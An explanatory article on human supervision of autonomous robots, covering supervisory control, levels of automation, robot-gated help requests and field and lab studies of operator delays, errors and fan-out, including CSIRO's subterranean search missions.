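# Human supervision of AI-driven robots and the delays and errors that supervisors add

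## What a robot's supervisor does and how supervision costs time and accuracy

A robot is autonomous to the extent that its own software, rather than a person, chooses its movements. Engineers generally consider autonomy a solved problem for repetitive tasks in fixed, simple surroundings (Li, 2019, *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*). Where the surroundings change, a person called the supervisor usually watches the robot, advises it or corrects it. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor changes what the robot would have done. Supervisors prevent collisions, free stuck robots and make decisions that the software handles badly. They also keep robots waiting, correct them when nothing is wrong, overlook faults and give bad instructions. How often each happens depends a good deal on how much of the work the supervisor still does.

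### From joystick to stop button

A robot cart carrying medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward might come to a bed that someone has left across the corridor.

Under teleoperation, an operator controls the cart directly from a distance. She watches the corridor through the cart's camera and steers round the bed with a joystick, and the cart has to stand still when she looks away. With waypoints, she only chooses the route, by clicking a few points on a map, including one beside the bed and one beyond it. The cart then drives itself from each point to the next and keeps clear of the walls.

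In directed autonomy, the supervisor sets tasks or priorities, such as which ward to serve first or which tray to deliver first, and the cart's software finds a way round the bed or chooses another corridor. In remote assistance, the cart stops when its software finds no path that it rates as safe, and the software sends a picture and a question to a person elsewhere, such as whether the gap on the left is wide enough. She answers or suggests a route, and the software controls the wheels throughout.

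In the least involved form of supervision, the supervisor has only a veto or a stop button. The cart displays its plan and goes ahead unless she objects within a few seconds, or it drives until she stops it. She can use a stop button to keep the cart from hitting the bed, but not to get the medicines to the ward. Li points out that guiding robots in general takes more than emergency stops.

One system can offer several of these forms. The engineer Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished two ways of combining a person's control with a computer's, sharing and trading, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air-defence crews. People and computers share control when each handles a different part of the job at the same time, as when cruise control holds a car's speed while the driver steers. They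 trade control when one takes the job over from the other. Sharing requires deciding who should do what, while trading requires deciding when to hand over, and a handover can come too early, too late or not at all.

### Supervisory control

Sheridan calls the broad middle of this range supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy define it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

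The idea came out of space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so nobody on Earth can steer one by joystick. Even a short delay spoils direct control of a robot arm, because the operator has to move it a little, stop, wait for the picture to catch up and move again. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, laboratory experiments had exposed the problem by 1965, and it appeared on a real mission with the early lunar lander Surveyor. His solution was to divide control between a computer at the remote site, which does the fast work of sensing, moving and correcting, and people on the ground, who send it goals. The division also helps where the link has no delay, because a computer beside the gripper can react to a slipping object sooner than a distant person can.

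*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a fuller scheme with two computers. The one at the supervisor's station displays information, gives advice and passes commands to the one at the machinery, which runs the task. Communication between them is typically delayed or limited in bandwidth, and one supervisor's station can serve many machines.

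Sheridan gives the supervisor five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the hospital, she plans the cart's run (which wards, in what order, what to do about a blocked corridor) and teaches the computer the plan by entering commands and settings. She monitors the run and intervenes with new instructions or direct control when something goes wrong. She then learns from the result, so that she can better predict the cart's behaviour next time. Hawley and colleagues describe these functions as three nested loops. The inner loop is monitoring, where an odd reading leads to a closer look. The middle loop runs from intervention back to teaching, because a person who has stepped in usually has to give the machine a new goal before she can leave it again. This step is easy to forget when estimating the time and accuracy lost to an intervention, because it comes after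 the robot is out of trouble. The outer loop runs from learning back to planning.

Sheridan sometimes counts six functions. His 1984 report adds discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and his short statement *Automation* adds diagnosing the problem. Noticing and understanding a fault are therefore also work, and they come before any correction. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, which compares the supervisor to someone who works through "a talented assistant", describes the same order. She must estimate the state of the system before she can judge whether it needs human skill at all, and this takes time even when her judgement is right.

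### Levels of automation

Sheridan also arranged the division of labour between person and computer on a scale of ten levels. In the version that Hawley and colleagues give, the computer

1. offers no help, and the person does everything;
2. lists all the possible actions;
3. narrows the list to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out the suggestion if the person approves;
6. carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time;
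7. acts, and then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it;
10. acts, and ignores the person.

A cart that proposes the gap on the left and waits for the supervisor's approval is at level 5. If it instead gives her five seconds to veto the proposal before driving on, it is at level 6. The difference matters when she is away, because the level 5 cart waits until she returns, while the level 6 cart drives on and hits the bed if the gap is too narrow.

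A single level of automation per robot is too coarse for design, because a robot does several kinds of work and can do each with a different degree of independence. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four classes, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. One hospital cart might sense, analyse and drive without help but need approval before it squeezes past a bed. Another might decide to pass the bed on its own but rely on a person to identify unfamiliar objects. A single scale could put both carts at the same level, though the first needs a supervisor who answers promptly and the second needs one who can see the objects clearly.

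Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars, the Patriot air-defence missile system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It also engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. The fault was in the analysis, so a designer deciding where to put a human check needs to consider analysis separately from the launching of missiles.

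*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* notes that the boundaries between classes can be so fine that experts struggle to assign levels of automation. It also notes that a high level of automation for action can create a supervision task that lower levels don't have, such as monitoring a cart that a porter would otherwise push. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so their predictions may not match what is observed. The levels are a decent vocabulary for describing what a designer has built, but not a sound basis for predicting human performance.

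### Who decides when to step in

Many robots now run on a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does and is usually a trained neural network. The cart's policy turns camera images into steering angles and speeds. Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, and training adjusts the network until its actions resemble theirs. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for each result, and training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely.

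*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes known weaknesses of both methods. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of practice, and a reward formula rarely captures everything people want. Imitation learning covers only the situations in the demonstrations, so a cart that drifts closer to the wall than any demonstrator did has no example to follow. Interactive imitation learning fills such gaps by having a person take over during training when the robot does badly. Her corrections become new examples.

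Intervention is human-gated when the supervisor decides to step in, and robot-gated when the robot's software requests help. The distinction also applies outside training, where a stop button is human-gated and remote assistance is mostly robot-gated. Human gating uses the supervisor's ability to foresee trouble, but she has to watch all the time. Robot gating frees her to do other things, provided the software can detect when it needs help.

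A robot often can't tell when it needs a supervisor's help. A common technique trains several versions of the robot's policy, measures how much their proposed actions vary, and requests help when the variance exceeds a fixed threshold. Cai and colleagues compared this signal with a human expert's decisions in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert thought intervention was necessary, but the signal failed to predict the danger. The signal also triggered a request on a curve that the trained policy was handling correctly.

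Cai and colleagues' alternative uses the expert's actions to learn when the robot should ask for help. It trains a function to score each action in each situation, with a target of −1 for actions the expert took and +1 for robot actions that differ from the expert's by more than a set tolerance. The robot requests help when the score of its intended action passes a threshold, and takes back control once it would act nearly as the person does. As the robot's policy improves, fewer of its actions score high, so it asks less often. A second term in the training spreads the scores to earlier moments, so that the robot can ask before it makes a mistake. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in human take-over cost and learning efficiency over Thrifty-DAgger, a method that relies on uncertainty. These results come from simulators, and the method still begins with some runs that a person watches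 from start to finish.

### The costs

Li justifies supervised autonomy by saying that human experts' opinions are the gold standard. Even if that is true, an expert can be busy, far away or slow.

If every supervisor is busy, a robot that needs help has to wait its turn. This queueing wait gets longer as each person supervises more robots, which is one limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance.

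Latency is the time it takes for signals to travel between robot and supervisor and be processed. It is why a guest in a satellite interview pauses for a second before answering. Johnston (2006) describes work on operating humanoid robots remotely with delays of 2 to 10 seconds. If an operator makes thirty small arm movements and has to wait ten seconds for the picture after each one, the waiting adds up to five minutes.

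Intervention delay is the time between the robot's error and the supervisor's reaction, and it exists even when the two are side by side. A driving instructor who brakes one second late at 50 km/h lets the car travel about 14 metres in that second. Barshi, writing about aviation, thinks people still struggle to switch from watching to acting in time, especially when the automation gives no sign that anything is wrong.

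Supervisors can also make three kinds of mistakes. A needless intervention interrupts a robot that would have succeeded on its own. A wrong instruction makes the robot do something worse than it would have chosen itself, as when a supervisor says left but means right. A missed failure is a fault that the supervisor should have caught but didn't. A reliable robot can make missed failures more likely, because people pay less attention when little happens.

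A supervisor's errors last longest when they enter the robot's training data. The procedure of Cai and colleagues stores the actions that the expert takes during an intervention and treats them as correct during training. The robot may therefore learn a clumsy correction and repeat it long after the intervention.

If a designer lowers the threshold at which robots request help, the supervisor will probably miss fewer failures, but she'll get more needless requests and the other robots will wait longer for her. The designer therefore has to judge whether an intervention prevents more loss than it causes through added waiting, work and mistakes.

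Whether a supervisor saves time depends on how often the cart hits something. Suppose, for illustration, that the unsupervised cart has a collision on one run in ten, and each collision causes an hour's delay. A supervisor who prevents nine out of ten collisions saves an average of 5.4 minutes per run. If each run also requires two minutes of waiting and one minute of her work, she saves more time than she uses. If the cart improves and has a collision on only one run in fifty, the same supervisor saves about 1.1 minutes per run but still uses three, before counting any mistakes of her own. This comparison counts only time, so it is not the right measure when the cart could hit a patient.

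## Search robots with and without an operator: the CSIRO experiments

The hospital cart calculations used invented numbers. Researchers can get real ones by sending the same robots over the same ground twice, with and without a supervisor. Many studies of search robots have done this only in simulators. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, did it with real robots at a Brisbane test site of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

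The CSIRO researchers modelled their missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels, underground stations and caves to look for "artifacts" such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. Teams scored one point for each report that gave the right kind of object and a location within 5 metres of its true position. In the final, in September 2021, only one person per team could supervise the robots. CSIRO's team tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break, so its robots were among the best of their time at searching by themselves.

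### The missions

Robinson and colleagues report 16 missions lasting 10 hours in total, but they compare supervised and unsupervised robots in only 12. The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, all with an operator. Operators controlled robots directly for 8.65 minutes of those four hours, mostly to send them into new areas, and every run scored four points. Since the operators had done so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots could manage without them.

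The 12 comparison missions ran for 30 minutes each over three days, with a different course layout and 16 artifacts each day. The team had two tracked all-terrain robots and two Spots, the four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics. Most missions used three robots, and two missions used all four. The robots build and share maps as they go. Their software turns each unexplored opening into a task. The robots then bid for tasks, and each task goes to the robot best placed and equipped for it.

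Two operators took part, each of whom had done about 100 earlier runs. In the supervised condition, the operator could steer a robot with a joystick, give it waypoints or mark parts of the map as priorities. He mostly marked priorities. Directed autonomy took up 70% of mission time and full autonomy 12%, while direct control took about two minutes per mission.

In the autonomous condition, the operator launched the robots and then could not intervene, even when one got stuck. He still checked every artifact report before it was submitted, because the detection software raised too many false alarms. In both conditions, a safety observer with an emergency stop walked behind each robot to prevent damage.

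| | With operator | Without operator |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to score | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

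The supervised robots did better on every measure except the last two, but some of these advantages are better supported than others. The mission-by-mission lists add up to 79 artifacts for the unsupervised robots, not 81. The other two are probably ones that the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes had run out. The safety figures count too few events to support any conclusion. Robinson and colleagues report a 34% reduction in the rate of emergency stops, but one event more or less would change that percentage greatly. One of the three events in the autonomous condition was a fall in which nobody pressed the stop.

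### Found sooner, reported later

In all six pairs of missions, the supervised robots detected their first artifact sooner, though on the third day's course the lead was only three or four seconds. An operator can look at a half-finished map, guess where the course continues and send a robot there, while the software works through the exploration points it already has. Direct control is also faster over short stretches. One operator explained that driving with a joystick let him avoid both the time a robot needs to plan and the lower top speed its software sets when the robot strays from the planned path.

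An artifact scored nothing, however, until the operator had looked at the report and submitted it, and the same operator was also busy directing the robots. In Mission 1, with an operator in charge, a robot detected a mannequin representing a survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the report until 10:58 and submitted it at 13:50. In Mission 2, on the same course, the unsupervised robots didn't detect the mannequin until 4:19, but the operator had submitted the report by 7:44. The mannequin was therefore scored about six minutes later in Mission 1, although the robots had found it about three and a half minutes sooner.

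Steering by joystick makes the operator's delays worse. In Mission 7, a Spot fell into a ditch, another robot was making slow progress and time was running out, so the operator took direct control. He said afterwards that nobody can do anything else while holding the joystick. In that mission he looked at a picture of a drill at 17:48 and submitted it at 27:18, nine and a half minutes later.

On average, a report took 1 minute 45 seconds longer to go from detection to score when the operator was also in charge of the robots. I expect the delay caused by divided attention itself to be smaller, but that is only a guess based on the experiment's design.

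The supervised mission always came first, so operators began the autonomous mission having just seen the same objects in the same places. They also had less to do in the autonomous mission, because the rules let them confirm a report but not correct its position. Nobody had asked the operators to be quick. Even so, Robinson and colleagues suggest reducing the delay by giving each operator fewer robots, or by relieving the person who reads the reports of directing robots.

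### One blocked passage

Most of the difference in artifacts found comes from Missions 5 and 6, where the robots found 14 with a supervisor and 7 without one. In three of the other five pairs of missions, the supervised and unsupervised robots found the same number (15, 14 and 16). In the remaining two, the supervised robots found 16 to the unsupervised robots' 13, and 15 to their 14. Excluding Missions 5 and 6, the supervised robots found 76 of 80 artifacts and the unsupervised robots found 72.

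The researchers added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap in the course. In Mission 6 a robot got through the gap but stopped on the other side because its software generated no task there. The operator, who could only watch, thought a short push with the joystick or a couple of waypoints would have got it moving again. Another robot caught some temporary fencing in its tracks and lost seven minutes. The robots detected nothing new between 12:21 and 25:02. Yet in Mission 8, on the same course, unsupervised robots found 14 artifacts, as many as the supervised robots had found in Mission 7.

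The course on the third day had fewer tight spots, and the robots covered the same amount of ground with and without the operator. In the last pair of missions, both teams found all 16 artifacts, and the unsupervised robots detected their last one almost four minutes sooner. The operator probably made little difference because, on an open course, every unexplored branch appears on the map as a task and some robot takes it, so he mostly chooses between places that the robots would reach anyway. He helps much more when the software has no task for a place that he can see is unexplored. His average advantage of about two artifacts per mission is therefore typical of hardly any of the missions, since he usually added little or nothing and doubled the score once.

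### Fourteen minutes in the final

Another finalist's run shows the same pattern in competition. Team MARBLE of the University of Colorado Boulder came third with 18 of the 40 artifacts, using two Spots and two wheeled robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) lists every time the team's supervisor took control of a robot that was already exploring, a total of five times in 60 minutes.

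Two of the five interventions mattered. Three minutes in, the supervisor spent 240 seconds steering a Spot through a narrow cave corridor. Later the supervisor spent 598 seconds steering the other Spot through fog in a tunnel and then let it explore by itself again. The two took 14 minutes together and led to eight artifacts, nearly half the team's score. (The text credits two to the cave and six to the fog, while the accompanying table has them the other way round.)

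Biggie and Heckman explain in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* that the software avoided the narrow cave because a robot is more likely to get stuck there. They think the robot might have got through the tunnel by itself if its software had been able to recognise fog. In both cases the supervisor took a risk to reach the ground beyond, and succeeded.

The other three interventions achieved nothing. The supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to steer a Spot down stairs and failed because the radio link kept dropping out. The supervisor also turned a robot back from the course exit twice, for just over 20 seconds. Biggie and colleagues call this caution, since the planning software already treated the area outside as explored and shouldn't have sent a robot there.

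Time at the joystick also took the supervisor away from other useful work. The supervisor found five artifacts in camera images that the detection software had missed, and scored two more by correcting positions that robots had reported. But the supervisor also overlooked three artifacts for which the robots had sent back information, and Biggie and colleagues attribute this to the workload.

The supervisor may have added fewer than eight artifacts to the total, though nobody ran the course without the supervisor for comparison. When the supervisor took over the robot that went into the fog, the robot's software had already planned a route to an unexplored part of the urban section, where the robot might have found something.

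### Interventions that did no good

After watching the robots work alone, both CSIRO operators said they had underestimated the robots. One concluded that he should "just leave them be" unless he had a clear reason to step in. The other said that in Mission 1 he had given a robot a couple of hints it probably hadn't needed. On an earlier cave run, operators who didn't trust the autonomy took control and caused robots to roll over, which damaged the hardware.

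Intervening for poor reasons doesn't always make a mission go worse. The operator in Mission 5 admitted that he was in a worse mood than the day before, because of trouble with the robots, and felt more inclined to step in. Yet his mission had the largest advantage over its unsupervised counterpart. Holding back can also lead to failures. In Mission 2, the same operator watched a Spot walk into a grassy area that he would have steered it away from, and it fell.

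These are the operators' own recollections. Robinson and colleagues didn't classify each intervention as necessary or unnecessary, so the share that wasted time is unknown. Both operators rated the supervised missions as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically, but did not rate their own performance as significantly better.

Robinson and colleagues also cite Robin Murphy, who studies robots at disasters, for the claim that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures, but her evidence doesn't show that. In *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*, an interview, Murphy says her book *Disaster Robotics* reviews 34 disasters and 13 failures that ended a robot's mission. She attributes about 51% of the cases to human error and then names the designer as a source of error, so the figure includes mistakes made long before any operator used the robot.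 The 51% can't be a share of the 13 failures, since the nearest possible share is seven of 13, or 54%, so it must come from some other count.

Murphy, Manzini and Peres counted human errors more directly, recording 51 in 34 small-drone missions after Hurricane Ian in Florida in 2022. None of the errors directly caused an aircraft to fail. They mostly caused delays, with 27 missions delivering their data late, but human error also kept four missions from being completed.

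*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that operator errors also made up a significant fraction of the mistakes in the team's first two events, but it gives no percentage. The team blamed the pressure, too little practice in unknown environments and the need to control several robots through several computers. It built a better interface before the final.

### Twenty-seven people and one intervention each

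The CSIRO operators were experts on their own system, but many supervisors won't be experts on theirs. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared people with different amounts of experience. The participants were 27 staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University: 11 novices, 11 intermediates who knew something about robotics or AI but not this simulator, and five experienced people.

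Each participant watched a simulated all-terrain robot explore four tunnels. The simulation used the same autonomy software and operator interface as CSIRO's team. The researchers had recorded the robot's runs beforehand, so everyone saw the same behaviour. In the first tunnel the robot got stuck in a narrow passage, in the second at a dead end, and in the fourth near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the third it kept moving, but late in the run it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short one it hadn't.

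Participants could intervene once per tunnel, by placing a waypoint. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later continued the simulation from that point to see how much ground the robot would cover. They compared the timing of each intervention with a baseline, the moment the robot had been stuck at the planned failure point for ten seconds.

Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall, whereas experienced participants gave the robot time to resolve the problem itself. One experienced participant thought afterwards that the robot would probably have recovered if he or she had been more patient.

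The groups also differed in where they sent the robot. Most people placed the waypoint close to the robot, but the experienced participants directed it away from the trouble. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow passage where it was going to get stuck.

Jiang and colleagues report that robots covered significantly more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than after help from novices or with no help. Robots helped by novices did not do significantly better than the unaided robot, and some of the novices' interventions made the robot do worse. In the third tunnel, the unaided robot did better than the robots that people had helped. It explored well for most of the run, so most interventions interrupted good exploration. Only a few participants noticed and corrected its one bad choice near the end.

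Participants' confidence in their interventions did not rise consistently with experience. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, intermediates at 4.17 and experienced participants at 6.8. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question.

The experiment can't show whether novices did badly because they intervened too early or because they placed their waypoints badly, since the same people did both. Researchers could separate the two by combining the novices' timing with the experienced participants' waypoints. The limit of one intervention per tunnel also makes an early intervention look worse than it might be in the field. A novice who used her waypoint before the robot reached the difficult spot had none left, while a supervisor on a real mission could intervene again.

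### Checking the statistics

Jiang and colleagues tested most of these differences with an analysis of variance, which calculates a ratio, F, of the variation between groups to the variation within them. A larger F gives a smaller p-value, which is the probability of getting an F at least that large if the groups didn't really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

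The calculation depends on the number of independent observations. Twenty-seven people made four choices each, for a total of 108. Subtracting one for each of the 12 combinations of group and tunnel leaves 96, the number of residual degrees of freedom that Jiang and colleagues report. This suggests that they counted every choice as independent. But a cautious person is likely to be cautious in all four tunnels, so one person's four choices are probably not independent of each other. Because expertise varies between people, the test of its effect should start from 27 people and subtract one for each of the three groups, leaving 24 degrees of freedom.

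| Effect of expertise on | Printed F | p with 96 degrees of freedom | p with 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention timing | 5.35 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Waypoint placement | 3.40 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| Area covered afterwards (robot alone as a fourth group) | 2.97 | 0.036 | about 0.05 |

The last column keeps the printed F values. A proper reanalysis would change those too, and would probably lower them if people behaved consistently from one tunnel to the next. The difference in timing would be the most likely to remain significant. The other two differences are borderline even with the printed values.

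The figures for area covered have a further problem. F for the differences between tunnels should equal the variation between tunnels divided by its degrees of freedom, over the residual variation divided by its own:

(2.75 × 10⁶ ÷ 3) ÷ (3.51 × 10⁸ ÷ 96) ≈ 0.25

The printed F is 38.42. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the residual, because the printed F and the printed effect size both imply a residual of about 2.3 × 10⁶. If so, the F values for area may well be right. The waypoint figures are also inconsistent. The same calculation gives an F of about 11.7 for the differences between tunnels, but the printed F is 35.97.

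Jiang and colleagues give p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of experienced and intermediate participants over novices and the robot alone. But no single pair of groups can differ by more than all the group differences taken together, so with an overall F of 2.97, the smallest p-value any pair could reach is about 0.004, before the usual correction for multiple comparisons. A misprint can't explain the pairwise results, which must either come from a different calculation or be wrong.

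The comparison with the unaided robot is weaker still, because the degrees of freedom imply only one robot run per tunnel, or four in all. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference between novices and the robot (p = 0.13) doesn't show whether novices helped, harmed or had no effect. The third tunnel is also a single example. If people's help was useful in three tunnels and harmful in one, the test for whether group differences varied between tunnels might have detected this, but its result was not significant (p = 0.54).

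The result for the confidence ratings is more reliable. The printed averages and spreads give an F of roughly 9 instead of the printed 23.29, but that would still be significant. The study therefore gives fair evidence that novices step in earlier and feel about as confident as experienced people do. Experienced people's help may plausibly lead to more ground covered, which fits the way they aimed their waypoints, but confirming this would take a larger study with more than five experienced people.

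### Waiting for the robot to ask

Jiang and colleagues also asked participants how they would like help to begin. Most preferred the robot to ask for it (p = 0.002). Each person answered only once, so this result avoids the problem of repeated choices by the same person. The preference looked stronger among novices, but expertise had no significant effect on the answers.

With robot-gated help, novices would not have to decide when to step in, which they seem to do too early. One CSIRO operator wanted something similar because he couldn't tell that a robot had a motor fault until he eventually checked on it and saw that it hadn't moved.

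A request of that kind is easy to build for a motor fault or a stopped robot, but much harder for the failures in which the operators helped most. The software had detected no problem to report in Mission 6, where it had no task beyond the gap, or in the third simulated tunnel, where the robot was driving normally along a route it had already explored.

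## How many robots one person can supervise

The CSIRO operators supervised only three or four robots each, and one operator still left a picture of a drill unreviewed for nine and a half minutes. Whether four robots are too many depends on two measures that Olsen and Goodrich introduced in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a supervisor needs to bring one robot back to acceptable work.

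### Measuring the two times

To measure a robot's neglect time, researchers have to keep the supervisor away from the robot, because a supervisor left to herself usually returns before its performance has dropped far. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, did this by giving supervisors secondary tasks that occupied them for a set period.

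Forty students at Brigham Young University guided simulated robots through mazes. Each student worked with a robot for as long as they liked and then clicked a button. The software locked that robot for 5 to 60 seconds while the student guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. Throughout, the software calculated the robot's performance as its progress towards the goal divided by the progress it could have made at top speed.

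Repeating this many times gave two curves, one for how performance falls during neglect and one for how it recovers with attention. To get a neglect time from them, the researchers had to choose the lowest performance they would accept. Interaction time was then the average time students spent with a robot after neglecting it for that long. Performance often kept falling for the first few seconds of an interaction, while the student worked out what the robot was doing, so a supervisor has to return to a robot a little before its performance reaches the minimum.

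After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity, while robots under joystick control and robots that students directed one junction at a time were at or near zero. Crandall and colleagues then had eight people guide a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as the secondary task. Performance again declined less under neglect with the waypoint method, but peak performance was now higher with junction-by-junction directions. The real robot's estimate of its own position was inexact, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints people had put on the map.

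Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* measures how long a robot stays active and how many robots one person can run, then uses those measurements to calculate how long each interaction takes. Interactions are hard to time directly because much of the time is spent looking and thinking.

### From two times to a number of robots

Suppose a robot works for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it works, the supervisor has time for 100 ÷ 20 = 5 interactions with other robots. Counting the original robot, she can supervise six. In general,

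fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With six robots, however, the supervisor is busy every second, and each robot has to need her just as she finishes with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*) cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below 70%, she could supervise only about four robots.

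Robots' needs also bunch together. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary at random around their averages of 100 and 20 seconds, following what statisticians call exponential distributions. Standard queueing theory then gives these results:

| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for her attention | Robots working by themselves at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 3 s | 1.6 |
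| 4 | 60% | 13 s | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 28 s | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 52 s | 4.6 |

Going from six robots to eight adds an average of only 0.6 working robots and nearly doubles the wait for the supervisor. These figures also apply only if the robots need help independently of one another. If one event stops many of them at once, as a blackout did to robotaxis in San Francisco, the wait is far longer.

Cummings and Mitchell include waiting in the formula:

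fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction involves 20 seconds of waiting, fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 100 ÷ 40 + 1 = 3.5, so in practice one person can supervise three robots.

This formula treats all waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. That is reasonable when a robot waits because she is idle and hasn't noticed it. But when a robot is queued because she is working on another, the formula counts the same seconds twice, as interaction for one robot and as waiting for the other. In the table, a team of six robots gets more work done than a team of four, even though its robots wait longer than 20 seconds on average. So the 3.5 is more useful as a warning about slow attention than as an estimate of the best team size. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula only as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not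 as an exact prediction.

Waits also get longer as the number of robots grows, so a wait time measured with four robots will be too high for a team of two and too low for a team of eight.

### Where the waiting comes from

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13.

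Three participants used each of the four displays. One display showed the schedule as a table of text and another as a timeline. The "active" display also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. With the "superactive" display, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale.

Cummings and Mitchell split the waiting by cause:

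| Cause | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator was dealing with another drone | 35.0 s |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 263.7 s |
| The operator was working on this drone's problem | 81.5 s |

Participants' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Some participants left a drone circling because they forgot to fire at a target, and some let a drone fly into a danger zone. With four drones, noticing problems sooner would therefore save much more time than working faster.

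The researchers inferred the figure for not noticing from mouse clicks, by counting the time when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. This count also includes any time an operator spent thinking about the problem before touching the mouse, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The fall was smallest with the superactive display, where operators mostly had to veto. The ranking of the displays is uncertain because only three people used each one. The effect of extra work is better supported, since each person did both sessions, and the waits from queueing and from not noticing both increased significantly in the harder one.

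### Switching and interruptions

The 81.5 seconds include the time an operator needs to work out again what is happening to a drone after thinking about something else. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately because mouse clicks show when she selects a drone, but not when she understands its situation.

Wong and Seet, in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, count this repeated effort among the differences between supervising several robots and supervising one. They also describe a rescue-robot competition in which one supervisor didn't realise that the robot's camera was pointing off-centre. The robot collided with things more often, and the team lost more than half its running time.

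Other duties also force a supervisor to switch attention. In the 2023 paper *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues tested 39 people at the University of Waterloo who had never used a robot-monitoring interface. About half watched video from four robots and the rest from nine. They had to report any robot that stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side without advancing.

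Each participant did this for two minutes without interruptions and for two minutes with each of two kinds of interruption. In one kind, the participant answered questions about a robot that might have a fault, and in the other, retyped a message of up to 85 characters to a colleague. Interruptions came after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring.

People watching nine robots reported a smaller share of the faults and took longer to report them. Interruptions did not significantly affect the share reported (p = 0.81) or the response time (p = 0.95), but they made the work feel harder, especially when they were unrelated messages rather than questions about the robots. Participants also found it harder to return to the robots after a message than after a question, by an average of 3.2 points on a 20-point scale.

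The response times leave out any time a robot spent waiting during an interruption. If a robot failed while the participant was interrupted, Dahiya and colleagues started the clock only when the participant returned to monitoring. Someone who types 200 characters a minute needs about 25 seconds for an 85-character message, so a robot that failed five seconds into the message would wait 20 seconds before the clock started. The experiment therefore shows only that participants did not respond noticeably more slowly once they were back. This may not hold for other work, because these faults were visible in the robots' current behaviour and participants had little to remember. An interruption would probably slow a supervisor more if they had to recall a half-finished plan for each robot.

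Dahiya and colleagues recommend postponing unrelated tasks or assigning monitoring and fault correction to different people. Robinson and colleagues suggested something similar for the CSIRO operators.

### Letting a computer choose the next robot

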